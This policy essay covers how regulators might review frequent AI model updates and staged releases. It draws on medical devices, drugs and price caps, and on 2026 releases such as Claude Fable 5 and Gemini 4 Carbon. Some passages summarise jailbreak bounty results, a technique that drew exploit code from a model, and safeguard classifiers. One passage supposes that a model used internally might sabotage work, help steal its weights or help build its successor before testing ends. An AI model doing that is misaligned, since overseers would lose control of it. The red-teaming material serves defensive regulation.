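Suppose a law exempts any update that gains fewer than 3 ECI points over the version it replaces. At 14 points a year, a developer could release five updates of 2.8 points each:

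| Update | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the reviewed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 14.0 |

None of the five needs a review, yet the model on sale at the end of the year is 14 points stronger than the one the agency examined. This can happen without the developer intending it. At 30 releases a year, roughly Google DeepMind's pace in autumn 2026, the same gain would average less than half a point per release.

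Safeguards can weaken in the same way. Imagine that the reviewed model blocks 98% of requests for help with an attack, and the agency accepts any update that is at most one percentage point worse than the version before it. After five updates, the model might block only 93%, and the share of requests that get through would have risen from 2% to 7%.

### Testing the rules in a simulation

Statisticians who study drug trials call this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for a diagnostic program that a manufacturer keeps updating. The simulation scored each version on sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update passed if tests showed it was better on at least one measure and no more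 than five percentage points worse on the other.

In one scenario, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures took turns to decline. In another, the versions improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. The final sensitivity depended heavily on which earlier version the regulator used for comparison:

| Compared with | Versions slowly decline | Versions rise and fall |
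|---|---|---|
| Last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| First approved version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| All earlier approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |

In the first scenario, comparing each update only with the last version let through about nine updates that each seemed acceptable but together left the program seven points worse than it started. Comparing only with the first version failed in the second scenario because, once the program had improved, a much worse version could still pass by beating the weak original. Comparing with every earlier approved version worked well in both scenarios.

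The strict rule delays some good updates. When every proposed version was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3% under the strict rule and 77.1% when each version was compared with the last. That difference seems acceptable, but the simulation assumes that patients and diseases stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that this kind of error control fails when conditions change, as they would for an AI model whose attackers keep learning.

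Frequent updates also make it more likely that a bad version will pass by luck. If a test wrongly passes one bad update in 20, a developer who submits 30 bad updates has a nearly 80% chance of getting at least one through. An agency that expects many submissions needs a stricter test for each, or fresh test questions and a limit on resubmissions.

### Medical devices that inherit their approval

The United States has allowed manufacturers to sell medical devices based on such comparisons since 1976. Under section 510(k) of the governing statute, the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. According to *US regulatory considerations for low field magnetic resonance imaging systems*, the two devices must have the same intended use. The new device must also have the same technological characteristics, or the manufacturer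 must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

Once the FDA clears a device, another manufacturer can use it as a predicate. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the ancestry of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. Most named only one or two predicates, but the median mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165 ancestors. Seven generations of AI updates at 2.8 points each would add almost 20 points in 17 months.

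In a 2013 *New England Journal of Medicine* article, Ardaugh and colleagues traced a metal-on-metal hip implant, DePuy's ASR XL, back through 95 devices to designs from before 1976, including metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because too many failed. The FDA cleared the ASR XL without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it and a related implant in 2010, after British registry data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. Clearance without trial data was normal for hips. *Improving the Postmarket Surveillance of Total Joint Arthroplasty Devices* counted 701 hip devices cleared through 510(k) between 1976 and 1995, and only 34 that went through a full application with clinical data.

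### How strong is the case against 510(k)?

The most widely cited evidence comes from Zuckerman and colleagues (2011), who studied 113 recalls of devices that could cause serious harm or death. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review by Kramer and colleagues, reports that 80 of the recalls (71%) involved devices the FDA had cleared through 510(k) and another eight (7%) involved devices exempt from review.

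The 71% is weaker evidence against the 510(k) route than it seems, because almost every device takes it. The same review's figures for 2003 to 2007 imply that 510(k) accounted for about 98% of applications for new devices, so devices with full approval were overrepresented among the serious recalls. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern in 28,556 devices. At any given time, a fully approved device was 2.7 times as likely as a 510(k) device to be recalled, and 7.3 times as likely to have a high-risk recall.

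Those ratios don't vindicate 510(k) either, because the FDA mostly reserves full approval for the most dangerous devices, such as pacemakers, and we would expect those to have more serious recalls however well the agency reviewed them. A more worrying detail in the Zuckerman study is that 13 of the 80 devices belonged to the highest risk class, which is supposed to go through full approval.

In 2011, an Institute of Medicine committee advising the FDA on the 510(k) route concluded that comparison with a predicate can't establish that a device is safe and effective, because nobody had established this for many of the original predicates. The committee recommended replacing the route, though it did not conclude that the devices on the market were unsafe. The FDA kept the route. Defenders argue that most of these devices pose modest risks and that patients benefit from getting small improvements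 quickly.

The institute's argument is the stronger one for AI. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* explains that equivalence shows, at best, that a device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate. It also cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices name a predicate that has been recalled. AI updates usually aim to make the model more capable, so even the limited assurance that nothing important has changed is rarely available.

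### Changes to a device already on sale

The FDA takes a better approach when a manufacturer modifies its own device. Its *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) advises the manufacturer to compare the changed device with the version in its most recent clearance, even if it has sold several modified versions since. The manufacturer should apply again once the changes together could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Improvements count too, since a change that makes a device work much better may also create new risks.

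The guidance prevents small changes from accumulating between clearances. But each clearance also compares the product with a predicate (a product already legally on the market), so the product can start drifting again from a new baseline. To stop the drift altogether, reviewers have to examine the whole product each time they reset the baseline.

The problem continues even after full approval. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* followed 373 fully approved devices, for which the FDA approved 10,766 later supplements, an average of 29 each. Devices with more supplements had more recalls. This association may not be causal, because complicated devices may need more changes and also fail more often.

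Companies will fight over which changes require a new review. According to Sidley (2017), the FDA tried in 2011 to update its guidance on when a change needs a new submission. Manufacturers complained that the update would greatly increase the number of submissions, and Congress took the extraordinary step of withdrawing the draft by statute. An AI agency would be in a stronger position if its founding law stated that changes count cumulatively toward the threshold for a new review.

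### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation provides a deadlier example of approval by derivation. The 737 first received its certificate in 1967, and in 2017 the FAA approved the MAX as an amendment to that certificate. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software that could push the nose down on the reading of a single sensor. Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not know by how much. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

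An international panel of aviation authorities recommended in 2019 that regulators assess each change by its effect on the whole aircraft. The same applies to AI, because an agency that tests only the retrained model may miss a danger that arises when the model uses a new tool or can get around a safeguard designed for its predecessor.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

The FDA has a newer option for medical devices that contain AI, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application. The FDA asks for a description of the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact (Exponent, 2025). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan exactly, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025). Other significant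 changes still need a new application.

A company that sells software for analysing skin lesions might plan to retrain it on pictures of more patients. The plan would specify where the pictures come from, which test each new version must pass and how the company will tell doctors about each update. The FDA would review this plan once instead of reviewing each retrained version.

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Of these plans, 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol for making them, a way to notify users and an impact assessment. The researchers called the low uptake a missed opportunity and could not identify the barriers. Their figures concern paperwork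 and don't measure how patients fared after an update under a plan.

A plan for a general-purpose model would have to rely more on results, because its developer can't list in advance everything that further training might change. The agency could approve a range. For example, the developer could release updates until the model was 7 ECI points above the reviewed version, as long as:

- scores on tests of hacking and biological weapons stayed below agreed limits;
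- the safeguards blocked about as many attacks as those of the best earlier version;
- the model gained no new kind of tool or access.

Steady growth makes such a plan easier to run because the agency can book reviewers in advance. At 14 points a year, the range would last about six months. If growth doubled, it would last three months, and the next review would automatically come sooner.

### When Europe treats a modified model as new

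A related question under the EU's AI Act is when a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a provider. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens only if the company's changes significantly alter how general or capable the model is, or how much systemic risk it poses, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). In the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the practical test is whether the modification used more than one-third of the original model's training compute. Freshfields notes that if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for a model with systemic risk is one-third of 10^25 operations.

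This limit is easy to apply but far too high to catch most dangerous changes. Removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of its original compute. Better methods will also reduce the compute that fine-tuning needs. If they reduce it sixfold each year, as they do for training in general, a modification that needs one-third of the original compute today will need less than 6% next year. Three companies could also modify a model in turn, each using just under one-third, and together use almost as much compute as the original developer, which a regulator would notice only by adding up their shares.

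Measuring behaviour would be more accurate. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's research service, describes two approaches. Testers can directly compare the two versions' capabilities or their answers to individual questions, or use proxies such as the compute and data that went into the change. Individual answers matter because two versions may both score 80% while getting different questions right. But behavioural tests cost more, and the developer learns the result only after making the change. A sensible regulator would use compute to identify the obvious cases and test behaviour in the rest.

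The compute test does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that whatever the developer builds on the same large training run remains the same model for legal purposes, however much it changes. This avoids disputes about when an update becomes a new model, but it means the law must rely on continuing duties to catch accumulated changes. The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes evaluation as integral to the model's entire lifecycle. That principle is useful only if it comes with dates or measurable triggers.

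The Code also contains a comparison rule. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers needn't publish certain summaries for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". As with hip implants, the value of this comparison depends on how thoroughly the older model was assessed.

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) identifies two kinds of "substantial modification": changes that affect the system's compliance with the requirements, and changes to its intended purpose. The Act exempts changes that the provider planned for in the initial assessment, much as the FDA does through its change plans.

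### What developers promise to test again

The leading developers' policies also vary in what they compare an update with. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, as well as significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. It covers incremental updates and distilled models only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This wording is poorly suited to steady growth, because an update that gains 2.8 points on schedule is neither unexpected nor, on its own, especially significant. A long series of such updates could therefore fall outside the policy.

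Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had a more precise rule. It compared each model with the last one to be comprehensively assessed, so small updates counted towards the next assessment. It required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better methods), or after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

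In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and replaced these numbers with judgement and a schedule. Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months on all its public models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. An analysis in a system card, the document that accompanies a release, counts as a public analysis. If every small update comes with a card, the baseline could rise each time, and a series of small updates might never trigger a separate analysis. The regular reports limit this problem, since at 14 points a year the frontier advances by at most about 7 points between them.

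Short testing intervals are hard to keep. Anthropic (2026) records in its change log that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The log also records Anthropic's promise to report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5. Because this baseline is fixed, a developer cannot avoid a report by releasing a series of small improvements, but as AI improves, almost every new model will need one.

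### Comparing four rules for a new review

An agency could review every update, only those that differ enough from the previous version, only those that differ enough from the last fully reviewed version, or whatever is on the market on a fixed date. The table applies these rules to the developer with five updates of 2.8 points a year, and then to one that releases ten such updates because growth has doubled:

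| When a full review is due | Reviews a year | Largest unreviewed gain | Reviews if growth doubles | Largest unreviewed gain if growth doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every update | 5 | None | 10 | None |
| 3 points above the previous version | 0 | 14 after one year, 28 after two | 0 | 28 after one year, 56 after two |
| 3 points above the last fully reviewed version | 2 or 3 | 2.8 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Once a year | 1 | 14 | 1 | 28 |

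Comparing each update with the previous version is the only rule that lets unreviewed changes accumulate without limit. Reviewing every update prevents this, but a developer with 30 releases a year would need 30 reviews. Reviewing on fixed dates limits how long changes can accumulate, but the model could still change by any amount between reviews.

Comparing each update with the last fully reviewed version works best, because a developer then gains nothing by splitting an upgrade into smaller pieces. A 3-point threshold is probably too low. A developer releasing many tiny updates would cross it every 78 days, so a 75-day review would barely finish before the next was due. A 7-point threshold would require about two reviews a year, which would cost roughly $740,000 per developer under the earlier staffing assumptions. The agency should also review models that fall less than a point short of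 the threshold, because the index isn't precise enough to distinguish 6.5 points from 7.

Besides gains in capability, the agency should require a new review when the developer publishes the weights, removes a safeguard or gives the model access to important new tools, and when a short test of a specific danger gives a worrying result. Such results can arrive suddenly. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after only a few days of internal tests, it had concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in its upcoming model Astra.

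A yearly review would be a useful backstop for models that stay below the threshold, because attackers may find new uses for a model that has hardly changed. Feng and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for medical software, in which experts carry out a comprehensive analysis every couple of years and an automatic procedure approves updates in between. That interval is too long for frontier AI, but the automatic procedure could handle most updates. An independent evaluator should run it and keep every fully reviewed version available, so that testers can give the old and new models the same tests on the same day.

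## Releasing in stages and watching the results

An automatic procedure can run thousands of tests on an update in a day, but it can't reproduce everything that millions of users will try. The reason for releasing a model in stages is to gather evidence that only real use can provide. Medicine has introduced new drugs in stages for decades, and its methods show how much can be concluded when a small group has no problems.

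### What each stage can detect

A phase I drug trial typically involves 20 to 100 people, phase II up to a few hundred, and phase III several hundred to several thousand. The small early trials can reveal only common harms, but they do so while few people are exposed. A drug that poisons one person in five would poison about 10 people in a trial of 50, but about 600 if the harm were first discovered in a trial of 3,000.

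A short calculation shows what each group can rule out. Suppose a harm strikes each user independently with probability p. The chance that all n users escape it is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

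| Stage | People, none of them harmed | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 50 | 6 in 100 |
| Phase II | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| Phase III | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Early sales | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Wide use | 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |

Ten thousand uses without harm rule out only rates of harm above about 3 in 10,000. If ten million people then use the product, up to 3,000 of them could still be harmed. This is why rare side effects usually appear only after a drug goes on sale, however well the company ran its trials.

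The rule works only if people would recognise the harm when it happened. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to study a painkiller already on the market. If none of 1,250 patients had liver trouble, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases from causes unrelated to the drug, so they needed comparison groups of patients who hadn't taken it.

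### Monitoring after approval, and the case of Vioxx

Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely heavily on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects, but *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported. If people report only a share r of the harms, an absence of reports from n users bounds the rate at about 3/(rn), instead of the 3/n that would apply if every harm were reported. With one harm in ten reported, an absence of reports from 10,000 users is no stronger evidence of safety than an absence of harms among 1,000 closely observed patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators' guidance therefore advises companies not to use these reports to calculate how common a side effect is.

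Reporting works worst for harms that are common anyway. A doctor who sees a rare liver disease in a young patient may suspect a new drug, but will rarely suspect one when a 65-year-old has a heart attack. This was the problem with Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from May 1999.

The first strong warning about Vioxx came from a trial, not from doctors' reports. Merck compared the drug with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 arthritis patients, mainly to see whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach. Vioxx was easier on the stomach, but about 0.5% of the patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen, or roughly 20 people compared with four. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* recounts that the researchers speculated that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so its data couldn't show whether Vioxx had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented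 them.

*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that the FDA received the trial results in June 2000 and that the label carried a heart warning from April 2002. It says Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial had found more heart attacks and strokes with it than with a placebo. Outside scientists had urged the FDA to ask for further safety trials, but the agency required only label changes, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*.

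The painkiller Vioxx probably caused far fewer than the often-repeated estimate of 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes, though even a tenth of that number would be a disaster. The estimate multiplies the more than 80 million people who took the drug by the 16 extra cases per 1,000 patients found in the last trial. But the extra risk in that trial appeared after 18 months of treatment, and many people take painkillers for only a few weeks.

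The 51 months from the first trial to the withdrawal would be far too long for AI. At 14 ECI points a year, the frontier would advance about 60 points in that time, and users would long since have moved on to other models. Congress strengthened drug monitoring in 2007 by giving the FDA power to order safety studies of approved drugs and telling it to build a system for searching insurance claims and medical records.

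Some harms from AI could be hard to spot, like extra heart attacks caused by a drug. Fraud, depression and faulty software were all common before chatbots, so a model could make them somewhat more common without anyone noticing. To detect this, a developer could choose at random which applicants get access first and compare them with those still waiting. Having an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% in some harm would require roughly 160,000 people in each group. That is more than most drug trials could enroll, but a small number for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

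### Provisional permission and late proof

Since 1992 the FDA has used accelerated approval to let some drugs for serious diseases onto the market on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, as long as the company later runs a trial to confirm the benefit. A regulator would be doing something similar if it let an AI model into wide use before all the evidence was in.

The results for cancer drugs are mixed. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* followed 167 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA granted accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 61% had gained full approval, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 19%, and 20% were undecided. Of the decided cases, nearly one in four ended in withdrawal. Withdrawal took a median of 3.8 years, during which patients took a drug that nobody had shown to work.

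Full approval doesn't always mean that patients live longer. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* examined 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020 and found evidence of longer survival for 27 of them and no such evidence for 30. For the other 33, the answer was unknown. One reason is that confirmatory trials often measure the same kind of early sign as the first trials. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* found that for 23 of 38 drugs approved between 2012 and 2017, every confirmatory trial used such a measure. Of the 16 drugs that had not gained full approval, nine still had unfinished trials.

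In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, trials that showed a high clinical benefit finished in a median of 2.3 years, compared with 3.9 years for the others. Large effects take less time to detect, and companies also have good reason to hurry a trial they expect to succeed. A regulator should probably treat a long delay as a mild warning.

Patients still have a strong case for early access. The successful drugs took a median of 3.1 years to move from accelerated to full approval, and many people with advanced cancer would have died waiting. Such patients may reasonably prefer an uncertain drug to none. This argument applies only partly to AI, because a cancer patient mostly risks their own health, while someone who uses a model to attack a hospital's computers endangers other people.

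Withdrawing a failed drug used to be slow. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal and kept the drug on the market until 2023. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require companies to have the confirmatory trial under way before approval, made companies report progress every six months, and simplified withdrawal. An AI regulator could go further and make every provisional permission expire on a set date unless the developer has delivered the promised evidence. Developers would then have a reason to finish their studies quickly.

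### Three staged releases in 2026

Anthropic began a staged release of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. It had concluded that the model was too good at hacking for general use, so it offered it only for defensive work through Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) names Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the partners, along with roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that Anthropic expanded the programme from about 50 organisations to about 200 in early June.

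The restriction was meant to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers had an equally good tool, and to give Anthropic time to build safeguards. It did little to measure how often the public would misuse the model. If each organisation counts as one independent user, 50 without an incident put an upper limit of 6% on the rate of misuse, and 200 lower that limit to 1.5%. The partners were also large, carefully chosen organisations with a strong interest in behaving well. Sceptics saw the restriction as marketing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares it to OpenAI's handling of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, when the company publicised the model's dangers while withholding it. The comparison is fair about the publicity, but GPT-2 couldn't find serious flaws in working software.

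Anthropic moved to general release on 9 June, nine weeks after the first stage. It sold one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, while Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, went to the Glasswing partners. Fable 5 uses separate AI systems, called classifiers, that are meant to detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. They pass these requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company also began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days to investigate attacks.

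Anthropic had announced in April that this second stage would depend on safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. Its main evidence that they were strong enough came from a programme that paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, ways of getting past a model's safeguards. In over 1,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

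If testers spend 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, then by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as one every 330 hours or so. At that highest plausible rate, 10,000 capable attackers spending ten hours each would make about 300 discoveries. Anthropic said that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them take enough time and effort that they could be caught before anyone used them widely.

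### The recall of Fable 5

General release lasted three days. On 12 June the US government banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that they could do the same. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026), the suspension lasted 19 days.

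This account comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making the flaw look small. But the company also reports that the government's own testers at CAISI judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the account is right, the government withdrew a product over a weakness that gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order contained no details of the concern and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

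The episode still shows that a government can withdraw a hosted model within hours, while Vioxx stayed on sale for more than four years after the first warning. The weakness was in deciding when to use that power. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It has four measures: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could find it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first measure. A regulator could adopt such a scale and state in advance which scores lead to a repair, a restriction or a full withdrawal, but it should not leave the scoring to the companies.

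### Thirteen days for Gemini 4 Carbon

Google moved much faster, giving Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cybersecurity teams through its Fairwind Program on 28 October. Under the terms described in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks an applicant's background, and the organisation may give access only to its internal security staff, must keep track of their use and may not share or resell access. The programme had more than 650 partners, according to Cornelißen's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), but only some of them got Carbon at first.

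Google said it would release Gemini 4 Carbon more widely "as soon as possible" once it had gathered feedback and worked on its guardrails (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). Outsiders could not tell from this when Google had met those conditions. The general release followed on 10 November, 13 days after the first stage, the same interval as for the previous model, Gemini 4 Argon. A version of Carbon with fewer safeguards stayed inside Fairwind (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*).

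Carbon's general release came one day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. That may be a coincidence, since Google could have just finished its work, and the identical interval for Argon suggests a routine. But if a company alone decides when to open the next stage, and nobody outside knows what test it uses, the public can't tell whether it acted for safety or commercial reasons.

Google (2026) says that an internal Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves each model release, and the company's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability levels that call for extra protection. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical review, welcomes recent improvements but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The other large developers have similar frameworks. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in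 Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes their common plan, in which a developer tests for a dangerous capability and adds safeguards if the model has it. This is a reasonable basis for a gate, but an outsider also needs to know how strong the safeguards must be.

### Setting the gates

A useful gate states the test, the number of attempts and the result needed before anyone has seen the data. Suppose the regulator wants 95% confidence that a safeguard fails in fewer than one attack in 1,000. The number of attempts needed depends on how many failures occur:

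| Failures | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

The developer must commit to a number of attempts beforehand. A developer that keeps adding attempts until the result looks good is much more likely to pass with a weak safeguard. It also shouldn't reach 3,000 by repeating one attack with small changes of wording, because those attempts are not independent.

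Between stages, the regulator needs incident reports from the developer and from the organisations with early access. AI developers can find incidents more easily than drug companies can, because they can search their own logs while drug companies wait for doctors to report problems. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule makes this possible for attacks spread over many sessions. To estimate what share of misuse the company catches, an evaluator could plant harmless imitations of an attack and count how many the monitors detect. If they detect half, r in the earlier formula is about 0.5, and the regulator can correct the bound accordingly. Each report should also include the total number of sessions, since ten incidents in 10,000 sessions is a much higher rate than ten in ten million.

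The jump between stages should be smaller than it was for Fable 5, which went from about 200 organisations to the whole public in one step. A middle stage of perhaps 100,000 randomly chosen customers, lasting two or three weeks, would show how ordinary people use the model while limiting how many of them a serious failure could reach. People paid to attack the model should have access during the same weeks, because most ordinary customers will never try to break it.

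Competition limits how long a staged release can take. The leading models are only months apart, so a company that kept its model restricted for half a year would probably see a rival release something equally capable to everyone. Once a comparable model is public, holding back the first one protects hardly anyone. A rule that applies the same stages to every frontier developer removes most of the pressure to skip them, at least among companies that the regulator can reach. Given both the competition and the time defenders need to make repairs, one to three months in total seems right for a model with dangerous new abilities. An ordinary update could go straight to the public.

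### Where the medical comparison fails

Staged release depends on being able to stop, which a developer can do with a hosted model but not with published weights. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps during 2019, each with a larger version. It could have cancelled the next step at any time, but it could not have taken back the versions it had already released. A developer that intends to publish weights could first offer hosted access for several months. Before publishing the weights, it would need a different test from the one used for hosted access. Evaluators would remove the model's safeguards, as users could, and measure what it can do without them.

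Internal use should count as the first stage of release, with its own gate, limits on what the model can access, and reports to the regulator. Staging that begins with the first outside users starts too late, as does approval at release. When Google announced Carbon, its own teams had already watched it work for days at a time on large bodies of code. The main danger inside the company comes from the model itself rather than from misuse by strangers. With broad access to code and computers, a model might sabotage something or help a thief steal the weights, and it might help build its successor before anyone has finished testing the current model.

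The largest difference from a drug trial is that people attacking an AI system learn from one another. The rule of three assumes a fixed rate of harm, which is reasonable for a drug's effect on the liver but not for attacks that people can share. A safeguard might hold against 10,000 attempts and then fail almost every time because somebody has posted a working jailbreak online. A regulator can learn from past success how hard the first jailbreak was to find, but very little about how often the safeguard will fail once that jailbreak spreads.

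Testing therefore has to continue after general release. An evaluator should repeat the attack tests every month with the newest techniques, and immediately when a serious jailbreak becomes public. If the safeguard no longer meets the standard it met for release, the developer should send the affected kinds of request to a weaker model, as Anthropic already does for hacking and biology, until the safeguard is fixed. Most customers would still have a working product, which would make it easier for officials to act before they are certain.

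## Requirements that tighten by formula

A safeguard can keep meeting the standard it met at release and still become too weak, because officials wrote that standard for weaker models. Officials can raise the standard at each scheduled review or write a rule that tightens it automatically. With an automatic rule, advocates of a stricter standard don't have to win the argument again every year. Telephone and bank regulators have used such formulas since the 1980s, with mixed results.

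### How a price cap works

In 1982 the British government was preparing to sell British Telecom (BT), the state telephone company, which had almost no competitors. Officials wanted to limit its rate of profit, but Alan Walters, the prime minister's economic adviser, preferred a levy that would shrink as BT's output grew. The minister asked the economist Stephen Littlechild to judge between the two plans. Littlechild (2024), in *Incentive Regulation from the Inside*, recalls that he liked neither. With about a week left to write his report, he adapted an idea from a proposed BT bond, under which the company would have kept its price rises at least two percentage points below inflation.

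Under his scheme, the average price of a basket of services could rise each year by no more than RPI − X. RPI is the rise in the retail price index, a British measure of inflation, and X is the real price cut that the regulator expects better productivity to pay for:

new price limit = old price limit × (1 + RPI − X)

If a regulator limits a company's profit rate, the company has little reason to cut costs, because lower costs soon lead to lower permitted prices. Under a price cap fixed for five years, the company keeps everything it saves beyond X. The regulator also has less work to do, because checking prices is easier than auditing a company's costs. Littlechild intended the cap to protect customers only until competition could do so.

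Suppose inflation is 5% a year and the basket costs £100 at the start. The table compares BT's first X with its highest:

| Year | Limit with X = 3 | Limit with X = 7.5 | Price if it followed inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £102.00 | £97.50 | £105.00 |
| 2 | £104.04 | £95.06 | £110.25 |
| 3 | £106.12 | £92.69 | £115.76 |
| 4 | £108.24 | £90.37 | £121.55 |
| 5 | £110.41 | £88.11 | £127.63 |

After five years, the real price has fallen by 13.5% with the lower X and by 31% with the higher one. The company's profits grow if it cuts its costs faster than the price falls, and its shareholders bear the difference if it cuts them more slowly.

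Much therefore depends on X. In February 1983 an MP asked in Parliament whether the formula assumed that BT was already efficient and that equipment would not get much cheaper (Hansard 1983). Littlechild expected the government and BT to agree on a number within weeks, but they took about 15 months. The Treasury wanted between 3 and 5, perhaps even 7.5, while BT wanted zero or at most 1. They settled on 3 only after adding long-distance calls to the basket, which made the target easier to meet. The formula ran automatically once in place, but people had to bargain over both the number and what it covered.

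### British Telecom's rising X

The regulator, Oftel, raised X three times in BT's first decade as a private company, and later relaxed the cap:

| Period | Limit on yearly price rises |
|---|---|
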